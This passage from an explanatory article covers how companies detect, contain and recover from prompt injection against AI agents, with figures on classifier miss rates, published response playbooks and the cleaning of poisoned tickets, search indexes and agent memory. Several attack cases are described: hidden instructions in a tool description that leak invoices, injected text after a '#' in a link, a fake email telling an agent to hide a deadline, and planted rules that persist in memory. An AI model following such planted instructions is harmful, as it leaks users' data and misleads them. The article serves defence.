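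Dingeto and Leeney add that developers have trained open-source filters on chat-style data instead of the content that tools return. A chat attack is typically a message from someone trying to get the model to break its rules. A tool may return a customer record with forty fields or a long email thread, and the planted text may be one sentence in the middle. A good score on chat messages is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work on a support queue.

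### Misses and false alarms

A classifier's miss rate is the share of injections it fails to flag, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The two rates have different denominators, so a single "accuracy" figure can hide a serious problem with either.

Anthropic ran the same automated attacker in its coding tests with the probes off and on, so the results give a rough estimate of the share of otherwise successful attacks that the probes miss. For Fable 5.1, the attack success rate fell from 56.87% to 12.80%, so roughly 23% of those attacks still got through. The figure is about 20% for Claude Opus 5 and 39% for Claude Fable 5. For Claude Sonnet 5 it is 81%, since the probes only reduced the success rate from 19.47% to 15.76%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Sonnet 5 resisted most of the attacks without the probes, and perhaps the ones that still worked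 were those that looked least like attacks.

These estimates come from an attacker trained on the test, and a classifier would probably do better against the crude templates common on public web pages. The probes stopped more than three-quarters of the successful attempts on Fable 5.1, but the number of scenarios with at least one success only fell from 38 to 36. The attacker needed more attempts, but the probes rarely blocked it entirely. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt have beaten many published defences, including some that were reported to stop every attack.

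This evidence is weakest on false alarms. Anthropic's injection results show what got past the probes but not how many harmless tool results the probes flagged. Without that number, nobody can judge how much the probes would disrupt daily use, since a classifier that flagged everything would miss nothing.

A company can measure the false-positive rate by running the classifier on its own past tickets and documents and having someone check the flagged ones. The sample has to be large. If the classifier flags none of 300 harmless documents, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. (A common rule of thumb sets the upper limit at three divided by the sample size.) For a company whose agents read 100,000 documents a day, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms daily. With no flags in 3,000 documents, the upper limit falls to 0.1%, or 100 false alarms a day.

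### 100,000 documents a day

Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 documents a day, five of which contain an injection. The company's classifier catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless documents. All these numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 99,495 | 99,995 |

On an average day, the company gets about 500 false alarms and four or five true ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, even though the classifier labels 99.5% of all documents correctly. Harmless documents outnumber injected ones by 20,000 to one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than true ones.

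Spending three minutes checking each alert would take staff about 25 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than three people. If the company instead quarantined every flagged document automatically, its agents would lose access to about 500 genuine documents a day. Quarantining an ordinary ticket makes the customer wait a little longer while an employee answers it, but quarantining the refund procedure could halt every refund the agent handles. Automatic quarantine is therefore much easier to justify for tickets from strangers than for shared internal documents, provided that staff can still read the tickets and release them quickly.

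A better threshold alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because for half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0045%, or one harmless document in 22,000, without the classifier missing more attacks. A second check on the flagged documents is more promising. For instance, the company could send an alert to a person only if the agent then requested a high-impact action in the same session. If the second check kept 90% of the true alarms and only 2% of the false ones, about 14 alerts a day would remain, four of them real. This estimate assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which a company should test on its own alerts before relying on it.

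False alarms also tend to come in groups. A security team's training material on prompt injection contains realistic examples, so a classifier may flag it every time an agent opens it. One supplier's email template could produce hundreds of alerts in a morning. After a person clears an item, the company can exempt that exact version, but exempting everything from the supplier would let through any instructions an attacker planted there.

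The classifier also misses an injection every other day on average, so one may have got through even on a day without a true alarm. Alerts are more likely to be real when attacks are more frequent. During a campaign that planted 500 injections a day, the same classifier would raise about 450 true alarms and 498 false ones, so nearly half of its alerts would be real. A company that normally lets flagged tickets wait for review could reasonably quarantine them automatically during such a campaign.

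### Other signals that open an incident

Because classifiers miss attacks, a response team has to be ready to start from other evidence. The most obvious source is an employee who notices something wrong, such as the odd passage in T-4821. Employees can add context that a classifier lacks, such as what a real handling note looks like. But people mostly see the agent's final answer, which may show no trace of an attack. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, an attack normally counted only if the model's reply also gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email told the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user received a normal-looking summary and had no reason to complain until the deadline had passed. Staff should therefore report missing items and unexplained results as well as suspicious text.

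A data-loss alert comes from software that checks outgoing mail and files for sensitive material, such as card numbers or customer lists. It could catch the email in the T-4821 case however the ticket was worded, but it may miss a leak through a service the company already trusts, as in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. The alert usually identifies the account that sent the data, which may belong to an employee who did nothing wrong.

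When no data has left by email, the first sign of a successful injection can be an odd change in a business system, such as a new mail-forwarding rule, a refund without a complaint behind it, or a public ticket reply that contains another customer's details. Such changes also have innocent explanations, including an agent's ordinary mistakes, and the harm may already have happened by the time someone sees one. But they are evidence of actions, whereas a classifier's alert on a document only concerns text. If an alert and an odd change occur in the same session, the team should treat the case as urgent even before it has traced one to the other.

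The last signal is a notice from a vendor or an outside researcher about a flaw in a product the company uses. It usually arrives without evidence that the company was a victim, but it may give a period and a type of injected source to search for, as Noma's advice to audit old Salesforce leads did. But someone has to read it promptly. At Cline, the attacker's issue appeared while Khan was still waiting for a substantive reply to a report of the flaw.

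## What published response plans tell a team to do

Most security teams have a written plan for ransomware or a hijacked email account. Very few have one for a successful prompt injection, according to *When the Playbook Breaks*, an August 2026 article by Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and other consultants at Deloitte Italy. Consultants have a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible because companies had little published guidance to copy until mid-2025. They now have at least four sets to choose from.

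### Who wrote the guidance

OWASP published its *GenAI Incident Response Guide* in July 2025. A panel of security practitioners wrote it after realising that their employers would probably turn to them when a generative AI system went wrong. The guide covers topics from poisoned training data to robots, and a small part of it deals with prompt injection.

The Coalition for Secure AI published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* on 27 October 2025. The Coalition is an industry project under the standards body OASIS, and the framework's editors include staff of Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and Trend Micro. The framework contains a step-by-step playbook for prompt injection that doesn't depend on one vendor's products.

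Japan's AI Safety Institute published the *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* in January 2026. The book is a conceptual framework, and the Institute leaves detailed procedures to later documents.

In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced a playbook for investigating activity in Copilot and its Azure AI services. It includes the necessary settings, log queries and detection patterns. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* names Microsoft's AeGIS organisation as the author. Microsoft's security staff give advice on containment and recovery in separate posts.

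None of the four organisations appears to have published results from trying its steps in a drill or a live incident. OWASP and the Coalition recommend quarterly tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through an imaginary attack, but they report none of their own. The Japanese scenarios are hypothetical. Microsoft says it uses its approach to containment and repair in its own response work, which is some evidence in its favour, but it gives no figures. Companies should treat all four plans as advice from experienced people and rehearse the steps before relying on them.

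### Declaring an incident

Someone has to decide whether an odd passage in T-4821 is an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI makes an incident commander accountable for that decision and for taking a model offline. Microsoft says the commander doesn't have to be the team's best technician, as long as everyone knows who is in charge.

OWASP proposes scoring an incident from 1 to 4 on each of five kinds of impact and using the highest score. In its example for the top level, the team has 15 minutes to start containing the incident, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. OWASP doesn't explain how it arrived at these times, and few companies could meet them unless they had already decided who may switch off which systems.

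The scoring also depends on knowing the impact, which the team won't know in the first 15 minutes. The team could give a provisional score based on what the agent could have done in that session. The support agent can send customer data outside the company, so T-4821 would start near the top of the scale and drop once the team confirmed from the mail log that nothing had left.

Microsoft argues that a false alarm does little harm, while raising a real alarm late can do a great deal. That is good advice for employees, but a classifier's alerts should pass a second check before they trigger the full response.

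### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

The plans differ on what comes next. The Coalition for Secure AI tells teams to make forensic copies before containing the incident. Microsoft tells them to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, also says to stop the harm first, and adds that containment should be reversible.

If the agent is sending out customer records, Microsoft's order is clearly right, because more records leave while the team makes its copies. But the Coalition also has a good reason for its order. A model may respond differently to the same input, so investigators need the original output and can't count on rerunning the session to reproduce what the agent did.

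A team can often contain an incident and preserve the evidence, because suspending a session, turning off the email tool or revoking an access token erases nothing. Resetting the agent's memory or purging its conversation history does destroy evidence. The Coalition lists both as containment measures for models with memory, but it also warns teams to contain incidents without destroying evidence. The safest order is to take the reversible steps first, then copy any evidence that might disappear, and then reset or purge.

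For T-4821, the team would turn off outgoing email for the agent and suspend the session without closing it. It would then save the session's context, any tool calls still waiting to run, the agent's memory and the ticket. It should also record the standing instructions and the model version. The Coalition's list includes copies of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which a company that rents its model can't make.

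Some of this evidence may not exist. Microsoft points out that AI products often keep few logs and delete them quickly to protect privacy, which leaves investigators with less evidence. A company has to decide how to balance privacy against the need for logs before an incident, because it can't recover prompts that were never recorded.

### How much to switch off

The AI Safety Institute recommends containing an incident at the smallest possible unit so the rest of the business can carry on. *AI Incident Response*, which Wise wrote for the security company Zenity, similarly calls containment "a scoping decision, not an off switch" and says controls on a session are often enough. How much to contain depends on where the planted text has reached and what the agent can still do.

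| What to pause | Enough when | Not enough when |
|---|---|---|
| One session | No other session read the planted text | Other sessions read it, or it reached shared memory |
| One tool, such as sending email | The attack depends on that tool | The agent can leak data another way, such as a public ticket reply |
| One connector, the link to another system | The planted text or the leak passes through that link | The text has already spread to other systems |
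| One credential | An outsider may hold it, or the team has no other way to stop the agent | Another credential gives the same access |
| The whole agent | The team can't tell which sessions or tools the attack reached | Other agents read the same material |

Pausing a session would achieve almost nothing in a scenario that Microsoft constructed to explain poisoned tool descriptions. A finance team builds an agent to answer questions about suppliers and connects it to the list of approved suppliers, Outlook and an outside service that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves it, but nobody does a separate security review. Later, a developer changes the service's tool description, the text an agent reads to learn when and how to use a tool. The tool's name and visible summary stay the same, but the new description contains a hidden instruction to summarise the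 last thirty unpaid invoices and attach the summary to the bank-details check, supposedly to help detect fraud.

An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent follows the description, and the service returns a normal-looking answer while passing the invoice summary to the attacker. The agent stays within its permissions, so there may be no alert. Microsoft names no victim, though it says the technique appeared against a growing range of company agents in 2026.

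Even if the team suspended the analyst's session, the next question about a supplier could cause the same leak, so the team has to disconnect the outside service, which stops bank checks for everyone. It should first save the tool description, which takes seconds, because whoever controls the service could change it back. Searching tickets and emails for planted text would find nothing.

A company can switch off just the faulty part of a system only if it can see which part is at fault. The AI Safety Institute therefore rates AI systems on both observability and controllability, and warns that companies that can control a system but not observe it will tend to overreact. In one of its hypothetical cases, a planning agent reads a report containing planted instructions and ships goods in the middle of the night. The company can't find the cause, and its managers cut back their use of AI. In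 the better version, a second AI system spots the command in the agent's logs and stops only the shipment.

The second system is also vulnerable because it has to read the planted text too. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI tools used in investigations, and suggests running them in isolation. A company could let such a monitor pause an agent but require a person to restart the agent. An attacker who fooled the monitor might then stop an agent unnecessarily or hide an attack, but couldn't use the monitor to restart an agent that the team had stopped.

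### The Coalition's prompt-injection playbook

The Coalition's playbook for prompt injection has these steps:

1. Software scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates.
2. If the software finds nothing, the process ends.
3. If it finds an injection, the response depends on where the text came from. For user input, the team suspends the session and a person reviews the prompts. For retrieved content, software filters the document, ranks it lower or removes it. For the agent's configuration, the team takes the agent offline.
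4. Security staff receive an alert with the trace attached.
5. The team logs the incident, and the process ends.

T-4821 is retrieved content, so it gets the mildest response. That is adequate if the scan runs before the agent reads the ticket, because there is nothing to undo. But if the agent reads the ticket at 09:02 and the scan catches it an hour later, filtering the ticket doesn't remove it from the session's context. The playbook has no step for suspending that session, listing the tool calls it made or reversing any of them. An analyst could complete every step while a mail-forwarding rule the agent created kept copying messages to the attacker.

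Security staff have the trace, so they could list the tool calls themselves. Elsewhere, the Coalition tells investigators to analyse tool use. The gap probably comes from the attacks the playbook was designed around. Its three branches match a case study in the same document, in which researchers attacked ChatGPT through user input, web content and agent configuration. Those attacks produced biased text, such as a favourable peer review or a recommendation for a fictional product, so there were no actions to reverse.

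The prompt-injection playbook also doesn't follow its own format, CACAO, an OASIS standard for playbooks that software can run. The Coalition lists the step types that CACAO allows, but the playbook uses one, "decision", that isn't on the list. A company would have to rewrite the playbook before automating it, and the error suggests that nobody had run this version in software that follows the standard.

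The missing step belongs straight after the scan, when the team should find every session that read the text, suspend those still running and list what they did. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre has better questions for this than the Coalition. It asks which users and sessions were involved, what content the system retrieved, which records it opened, which tools it called and what happened as a result. It also asks whether data left the company and whether any settings changed.

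In Microsoft's June playbook, investigators establish which agents the company has, how it configured them and what data they may use, then check whether the agents used that access as expected. This could uncover an attack that no scanner detected, but only if someone has written down what the agents are supposed to do.

### Removing the cause

Most of OWASP's advice on removing the cause concerns damaged models. OWASP tells teams to verify the model's files, clean its training data and retrain it if necessary. None of this would help with T-4821, where the attacker hasn't changed the model. The cause is partly the planted text, including any copies, and partly a setup that lets a stranger's text influence an agent that can send data out. If the company removes only the text, an attacker can do the same thing with another ticket.

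Microsoft divides the repair into three stages. In the first hour, the team blocks known bad inputs and restricts access. Over the next 24 hours, it searches for related cases and widens the blocks. It then makes lasting changes, such as updating a classifier or the model. Microsoft calls block lists "a losing proposition" as a permanent solution because attackers adapt. A customer usually can't update the model, so it will more often make lasting changes to the agent's tools. For example, it could stop the support agent from emailing new addresses in any session where the agent has read an outsider's ticket.

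The plans also differ on which credentials to replace. OWASP recommends replacing keys, tokens and other secrets used during the exposure. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends replacing every key that a compromised plugin or other integration could have accessed. The wider rule is safer for an agent that can read files or run commands, like Cline's bot, because the agent may have copied a secret it never used. In the T-4821 case, the surrounding software would normally hold the email credential without showing it to the model, so the planted text probably couldn't have leaked it. Revoking the credential might still be a quick way to stop the agent.

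The team should close the attacker's route before it issues new credentials, or the replacements may leak in the same way. It then has to check that the old credentials no longer work, which Cline failed to do. Some systems still accept access tokens issued before the change until those tokens expire, so a test right afterwards may show that the agent still has access.

### Undoing what the agent did

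The four sets of guidance include little advice on reversing an agent's actions. OWASP includes decisions, such as approving fraudulent transactions, in the damage to measure, and advises companies to recheck everything a compromised outside model produced. CACAO has standard activities for reverting a system and restoring data, but the Coalition's prompt-injection playbook uses neither.

A team can build its own procedure from the list of tool calls. It should start with changes that are still doing harm, such as a mail-forwarding rule or a new user account, and save a copy of each before removing it. Restoring only the affected fields in the customer database is usually better than restoring all of it, because employees will have made legitimate changes since the attack. The payment provider may be able to stop a refund that hasn't gone through. Nobody can reliably take back an email to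 an outside address, so the team can only treat the data as disclosed and ask the recipient to delete it. An employee or conventional software should make these corrections, because the agent's context may still contain the planted text.

A promise to a customer can be harder to reverse. In another hypothetical case from the AI Safety Institute, an attacker alters an FAQ database so that a call-centre AI tells customers that all returns are free. The Institute cites a United Nations model law on automated contracts, which countries can adopt in their own legislation. Under the model law, an automated system's action counts as that of whoever uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. However, the other party can't rely on an action if they knew, or should have known, that the system's user didn't expect it. An attacker who planted the promise therefore couldn't rely on it,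 but a customer who only asked about returns might well be entitled to a free one.

Sometimes an employee's decision also needs correcting. In a scenario Microsoft constructed, a finance analyst clicks an emailed link to a news article and asks an unapproved AI tool to summarize it. The attacker has added an instruction after a # sign at the end of the link to make the summary highly negative. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the website, so the instruction wouldn't appear in the site's logs, but the AI tool puts the whole address into its prompt. The tool calls no other tools and leaks no data, but it gives the analyst a misleading summary.

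Microsoft's response has five steps: find out which AI tools employees use, monitor their prompts, restrict their access, investigate, and keep watching afterwards. Microsoft matches the steps to its own security products and predicts that the team would contain the incident "without data loss", although the scenario involves no data loss. The steps don't include warning the analyst or checking whether anyone acted on the summary. If the analyst had already advised selling an investment, correcting that advice would be the most urgent task.

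### Vendors, customers and regulators

The Coalition for Secure AI assigns providers responsibility for the model's robustness, its built-in safeguards and the servers it runs on. Customers are responsible for controlling the prompts and context, filtering content in their own applications, monitoring compliance and detecting incidents. The company is therefore responsible for noticing T-4821, even if the vendor holds the only complete record of the session.

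The AI Safety Institute's scenarios show how this arrangement can fail. After the unauthorised shipment, the model's developer tells the customer that the model is normal, the company that supplied the agent blames an unexpected command, and nobody can establish the cause. OWASP advises customers to ask the provider for a detailed report on the cause and the repairs, and to check the contract for audit rights and duties to report breaches. Customers should negotiate those rights, along with access to session traces, before signing. When only the vendor can fix the flaw, as with EchoLeak, the customer may still be able to disconnect the product or limit what it can read.

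An incident may also trigger a legal reporting deadline. The *AI Incident Response Playbook* from Polygraf AI, which sells AI security products, highlights two in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. The EU's AI Act sets a deadline for providers of high-risk AI systems, which can be as short as two days for widespread serious incidents. An ordinary support agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

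The Coalition lists other laws that may apply but leaves out their deadlines. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers critical sectors such as energy and transport, requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Under the EU's DORA regulation, a bank can have as little as four hours to report an incident after classifying it as major. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA allows up to 60 days to notify affected patients, and every state has its own breach law. A company may face several of these laws at once, so it should have a lawyer list the ones that apply in advance.

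The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for telling the regulator runs from when the company becomes aware of a breach, though the company doesn't have to report one that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A mail log showing that customer data went to a stranger would usually start the deadline, but finding planted text in T-4821 normally wouldn't be enough. Tracing the whole attack could take longer than 72 hours, so the GDPR allows companies to report what they know and add the rest later.

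### Restarting the agent

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the attack, then restoring service in phases with formal approval and closer monitoring. Microsoft recommends a period of monitoring after each stage of the repair, because an attack that fails in one test may succeed in the next. Neither specifies how many tests to run or how long to monitor.

The rule of thumb for false alarms gives a rough idea of how many tests to run. If a company runs 300 replays of T-4821 on an isolated copy of the repaired agent and every attack fails, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a successful attack, which is feasible for a short ticket but slow and expensive for an agent that works for an hour on each case. The company should also test variations, because these results apply only to the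 original wording.

Doing all this within the eight hours OWASP suggests for restoring service after a critical incident is hard, but a phased restart makes it easier. On the first day, the support agent could read tickets and draft replies for employees to send, provided the team had quarantined T-4821 and cleared the agent's memory. It could regain the ability to change records once the team had accounted for every tool call in the exposed sessions, and the ability to email outsiders and issue refunds last. If missing logs prevent that accounting, the company should keep requiring human approval for those tools, because more testing of the repaired agent won't reveal what the old one did.

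## Quarantining the source and its copies

Investigators need ticket T-4821 exactly as it arrived, and support staff need to answer the complaint in it, but no AI agent should read it again. How to manage this depends on where the text is. A company controls its own ticketing system, shares control of a document with everyone who can edit it, and has no control over someone else's website.

Whatever the source, the team should first pause the scheduled jobs that copy material into search indexes and agent memory, because they may make more copies during the cleanup. Responders can also spread the suspicious passage themselves by pasting it into a chat channel that agents read. They should refer to the ticket by number and keep the passage in a store that no agent or index can reach.

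### Tickets

For T-4821, a sensible order is:

1. Block agents from reading the ticket, using a rule in the software that retrieves tickets. A warning typed into the ticket is only more text for the model to weigh. Removing the agent's own account may not work either, because some agents borrow the rights of whichever employee started them.
2. Export the raw ticket, including the original email or form submission, attachments, comments and edit history. A screenshot would miss white text and non-printing characters.
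3. Search for other tickets with the same sender, attachment or wording, including any that staff have merged with this one.
4. Have an employee open a new ticket and describe the complaint in their own words. Copying and pasting could bring the planted passage along.

Moving T-4821 to a restricted queue might trigger a workflow that starts another agent, so somebody should check the workflow rules first. Replies are a more persistent problem because email programs usually quote earlier messages, so the passage may come back inside the customer's next reply. Replies on that thread should therefore go to the restricted queue too.

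The customer named on the ticket may be innocent, for example if someone else has taken over their mailbox. Staff can still answer the complaint using contact details already on file. An email containing an injection needs the same treatment as a ticket, in every mailbox that received it.

### Documents

With a shared document, the team should save the version the agent read, because an attacker with editing rights may have since removed the passage from the current one. The team should also record the saved file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash, so investigators can use it to show that nobody has altered the evidence.

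The next step is to remove the agents' access. A document may inherit permissions from its folder, and a search index may keep its own copy of those permissions until the next sync. An agent that can no longer open the file could therefore still find its text through search. The team can check by running a search with the agent's permissions.

A hash search finds exact duplicates, such as the same attachment in ten mailboxes, but it misses a PDF export or a copy with one extra space. To find those, responders need to search text for distinctive phrases and check the records of who copied or exported the file.

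If the planted text is in a document that is hard to do without, such as the refund procedure, the document's owner can check the last approved version and publish it at a new location for agents to use. Restoring that version in place would leave the injected one in the file's history, where some tools could still read it.

### Web pages

A company can't quarantine a web page it doesn't control, so it has to keep its agents away from the page and save the content they retrieved. The best evidence is the copy in the agent trace, because the page may have changed since. The site can also serve different versions depending on the visitor's country or login, or whether the visitor is an ordinary browser or software that identifies itself as an AI agent. An investigator who opens the address and finds nothing wrong therefore can't rule the page out as the source.

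If the trace doesn't include the page, someone should fetch it with conventional software on an isolated machine, once with the agent's browser settings and location and once with ordinary ones. They should record the page's source code, the time, any redirects and the full address, including anything after a # sign. Fetching the page again may alert the attacker, and it shows only what the site sends now.

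The team should then block the address in the agent's browsing tool. A block on the company's network may not be enough, because some AI vendors fetch pages from their own servers. If a domain exists only for a scam, like the fake documentation site that Zscaler found, it makes sense to block all of it. Blocking all of a site where thousands of people publish, such as GitHub, would cut the agent off from too much, but an attacker can easily get around a block on one page by creating another. If the agent needs only a few sites, it is safer to let it open only those on an approved list.

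Blocking the address also doesn't remove saved copies. The browsing tool may keep a cache, and so may a proxy server that many agents share. Unless the team clears both, an agent could still read the page from a cache.

### How a search index keeps a copy

Agents often search an index instead of the original documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual technique, software splits each document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. It computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and stores it with the chunk's text and a reference to the source. When an agent searches, the software computes an embedding of the query and puts the few chunks with the closest embeddings into the model's context.

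Chunks often overlap so that a sentence near a boundary keeps some of its surrounding text. Suppose software splits a 900-word document into chunks of up to 300 words, each sharing 50 words with the next. The chunks cover words 1–300, 251–550, 501–800 and 751–900. A planted passage at words 505–544 would be in both the second and third chunks, and removing only one of them would leave the passage searchable in the other.

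Each chunk contains its own copy of the text, so deleting the original doesn't delete the chunks. They disappear only if the sync job detects the deletion and removes everything that came from that document. A job that checks only for new and changed files would leave them in place. The company may also have several indexes, and each may have backups.

The fastest response is a filter that drops every chunk from T-4821 before it reaches a model. *The Price of Safety* (2026), which compares defences for agent memory, calls this a read-time defence because it leaves the stored material unchanged. The filter suits an investigation because the team can apply it at once and reverse it. The team can then save copies of the chunks and delete the originals by source reference, since a search for the planted words could miss a chunk that contains only half the passage.

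The Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for poisoned retrieval follows a similar order. The team temporarily removes the item from the index, people review and clean it, and software recomputes the embeddings and rebuilds the index. The Coalition also recommends saving the state of the index before containment. However, it wrote the playbook for an attack on product tags, which a reviewer can correct at the source. The text of T-4821 has to stay unchanged as evidence, so rebuilding the index from the ticketing system would restore the planted passage unless the team excluded the ticket first.

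### Tracing a poisoned passage

Sometimes the team knows that an answer was wrong but not which document caused it. An attacker needs only a few passages to cause a wrong answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) planted five passages per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. A system running on GPT-4o-mini then gave the attacker's chosen response to between 69% and 100% of the questions, depending on the attack and the collection.

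GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and some newer models are harder to fool. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) found that GPT-5-mini gave a planted answer in 3% to 10% of cases, compared with 40% to 95% for four open models. But this was mostly because GPT-5-mini declined to answer at least 88% of the time. An attacker who only wants to stop a help desk from answering questions might therefore still succeed.

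RAGForensics, the first system built to trace such passages, starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe how it works:

1. It retrieves the five passages closest to the question.
2. A language model judges whether each passage encourages the wrong answer, ignoring whether that answer is true.
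3. It removes the passages that the model flags and searches again.
4. It stops when it has found five harmless passages.

Searching again matters because removing one poisoned passage can bring up another that previously ranked sixth. The team tested RAGForensics on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three collections. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. When attackers who knew the method added the correct answer to their passages as a disguise, the highest miss rate rose to 4.7%.

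*Who Taught the Lie?*, which has the same lead authors as the RAGForensics paper, found that RAGForensics can miss passages that make a system refuse to answer. Four of the nine main attacks it tested caused such refusals. On two collections, RAGForensics missed between 54% and 87% of the passages responsible, and across all five collections, the attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after its clean-up. RAGForensics looks for passages that resemble the wrong answer, and a passage that causes a refusal may not resemble it.

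The replacement, RAGOrigin, works down the search ranking in small batches and checks which batches reproduce the bad response. It scores each passage on how closely it matches the question and how much it raises the probability of that response, then divides the passages into a suspicious group and a harmless one. It missed at most 1% of poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless ones. But Zhang and colleagues designed it for errors caused by an attack, and it always produces a suspicious group, even when the model simply made a mistake. RAGForensics checks for this by removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, the passages probably weren't the cause.

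Both methods identify whole passages, which may be mostly harmless. On one of Cui and Liu's collections, at least 92% of the text flagged by such methods was harmless. Their own system, RAGCharacter, hides one chunk at a time and reruns the question to see whether the wrong answer goes away, then does the same with sentences and phrases. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the planted text, it averaged between 0.86 and 0.98 across five attacks on that collection, and between 0.69 and 0.96 on a harder one.

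That precision is useful when the planted text is in a long procedure that agents need. It isn't worth the trouble for T-4821, since staff already have a clean ticket and a small remnant could still be dangerous. RAGCharacter also requires a log of the exact text that entered the prompt. All three papers tested question answering, so it is unclear whether these methods would find an instruction that made an agent send an email and then give a normal-looking reply.

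### Four copies of T-4821

Suppose the odd passage had spread to four places before anyone noticed it. The sync job had added the ticket to the search index. The agent had written a case summary in the customer's record, saved a note in its long-term memory about how to handle such complaints, and sent a message asking a billing agent to prepare the customer data.

| Copy | How to find it | How to disable it |
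|---|---|---|
| Index entry | Look up every chunk that came from T-4821, in every index | Filter it out, save it, delete it and exclude the ticket from future syncs |
| Case summary | List the records that exposed sessions changed | Hide the summary from agents and have an employee write a new one |
| Memory note | List what exposed sessions saved, and compare the memory with a snapshot from before 09:02 | Switch the note off, save a copy, and suspend sessions that have already loaded it |
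| Message to the billing agent | Check the message queue and both agents' traces | Withdraw it if unread. Otherwise, treat the billing agent's session as exposed |

Only the index entry is sure to contain the ticket's wording. The memory note might say only that billing complaints require a copy of the customer's data, with no mention of T-4821. The agent wrote the note, so it also looks genuine. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested defences against three scripted memory attacks. Digital signatures, which prove who wrote an entry, stopped only one. Recording which earlier entries had influenced each new one, and refusing sensitive actions that depended on outside text, stopped all three. Because the script fixed the attackers' behaviour and called no real model, the test shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't show how it would perform in a company.

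Records of influence can also fade. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the estimated strength of each link in a chain is 0.9 at the first step and falls by 30% at each later one. After *k* steps it is:

0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

That gives 0.31 at the fourth rewrite and 0.22 at the fifth, so a system that ignored links weaker than 0.3 would lose track of planted text at the fifth rewrite.

A company without such records can do a cruder version by hand. It lists every session that read T-4821 and everything those sessions wrote, then every session that read any of that, and so on until nothing new turns up. The list will include many harmless items, but making it doesn't depend on recognising the planted idea after it has been reworded.

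*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring a clean-up against all discovered copies, not only the first one reported. If the team finds twelve copies and disables eleven, the clean-up is only about 92% complete, even if the AI can no longer read the original ticket. The percentage excludes undiscovered copies, so a team that searches carelessly can still score 100%.

### Cleaning an agent's memory

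Memory needs the most care because planted text may do nothing until long after the agent reads it. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested 360 texts, PDFs and images that each asked the agent to remember a harmful rule. A typical rule was to invite an outsider to every new calendar event. The tests used two agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, running on two DeepSeek models and one Qwen model instead of Claude. The rule entered memory in 73.7% of OpenClaw's trials and 66.9% of Claude Code's. In later sessions, ordinary requests then caused a leak 55.5% of the time in OpenClaw and 81.7% of the time in Claude Code.

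With the Qwen model, Claude Code leaked data in 6.4% of trials during the original session, but in 70% during later sessions. A team that checked only the session that read the document would usually have found no leak. Waiting wouldn't reliably have helped. In a test of Claude Code on a DeepSeek model, the calendar rule still worked 93% of the time after five unrelated tasks, down from 97% at the start, while the form-filling rule fell from 87% to 50%.

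Huang and colleagues also tried reminding the agent, before and after each user request, not to save rules from outside sources and to ask before acting on a stored rule that might disclose information. The reminder almost stopped the calendar rule from entering memory through images and PDFs, but worked less well on plain text. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder made practically no difference, and leaks continued in about 97% of trials. Responders therefore still need to find the stored rule, even if they strengthen the system prompt.

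Agents are also unreliable at removing malicious content from their own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. Malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, but some of it arrived as a direct instruction, so this isn't the rate for planted documents alone. When the agents then had to correct their memories, they removed the malicious content and kept every required harmless memory in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases. The choice of memory system changed that rate by as much as 41 percentage points, so a company should test the one it uses.

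One example shows how a summary can make an instruction more dangerous. A supplier's PDF contains a temporary payment procedure that expires on 30 June. The agent saves the payment details but drops the expiry date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. An investigator who compared the memory note with the PDF might miss the problem, because every word in the note came from the document.

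Wiping the memory is safer than leaving the rule there, but it also destroys what the agent has learned about customers and procedures. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memory, scores recovery in a way that penalises both extremes. If *E* is the share of poisoned entries removed, *U* the share of useful memory kept and *R* the resistance to the poison coming back, the score is:

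2EU / (E + U) × R

Doing nothing makes *E* zero and wiping everything makes *U* zero, so both score zero. Removing 90% of the poison and keeping 60% of the useful memory would score 0.72 if none of the poison came back.

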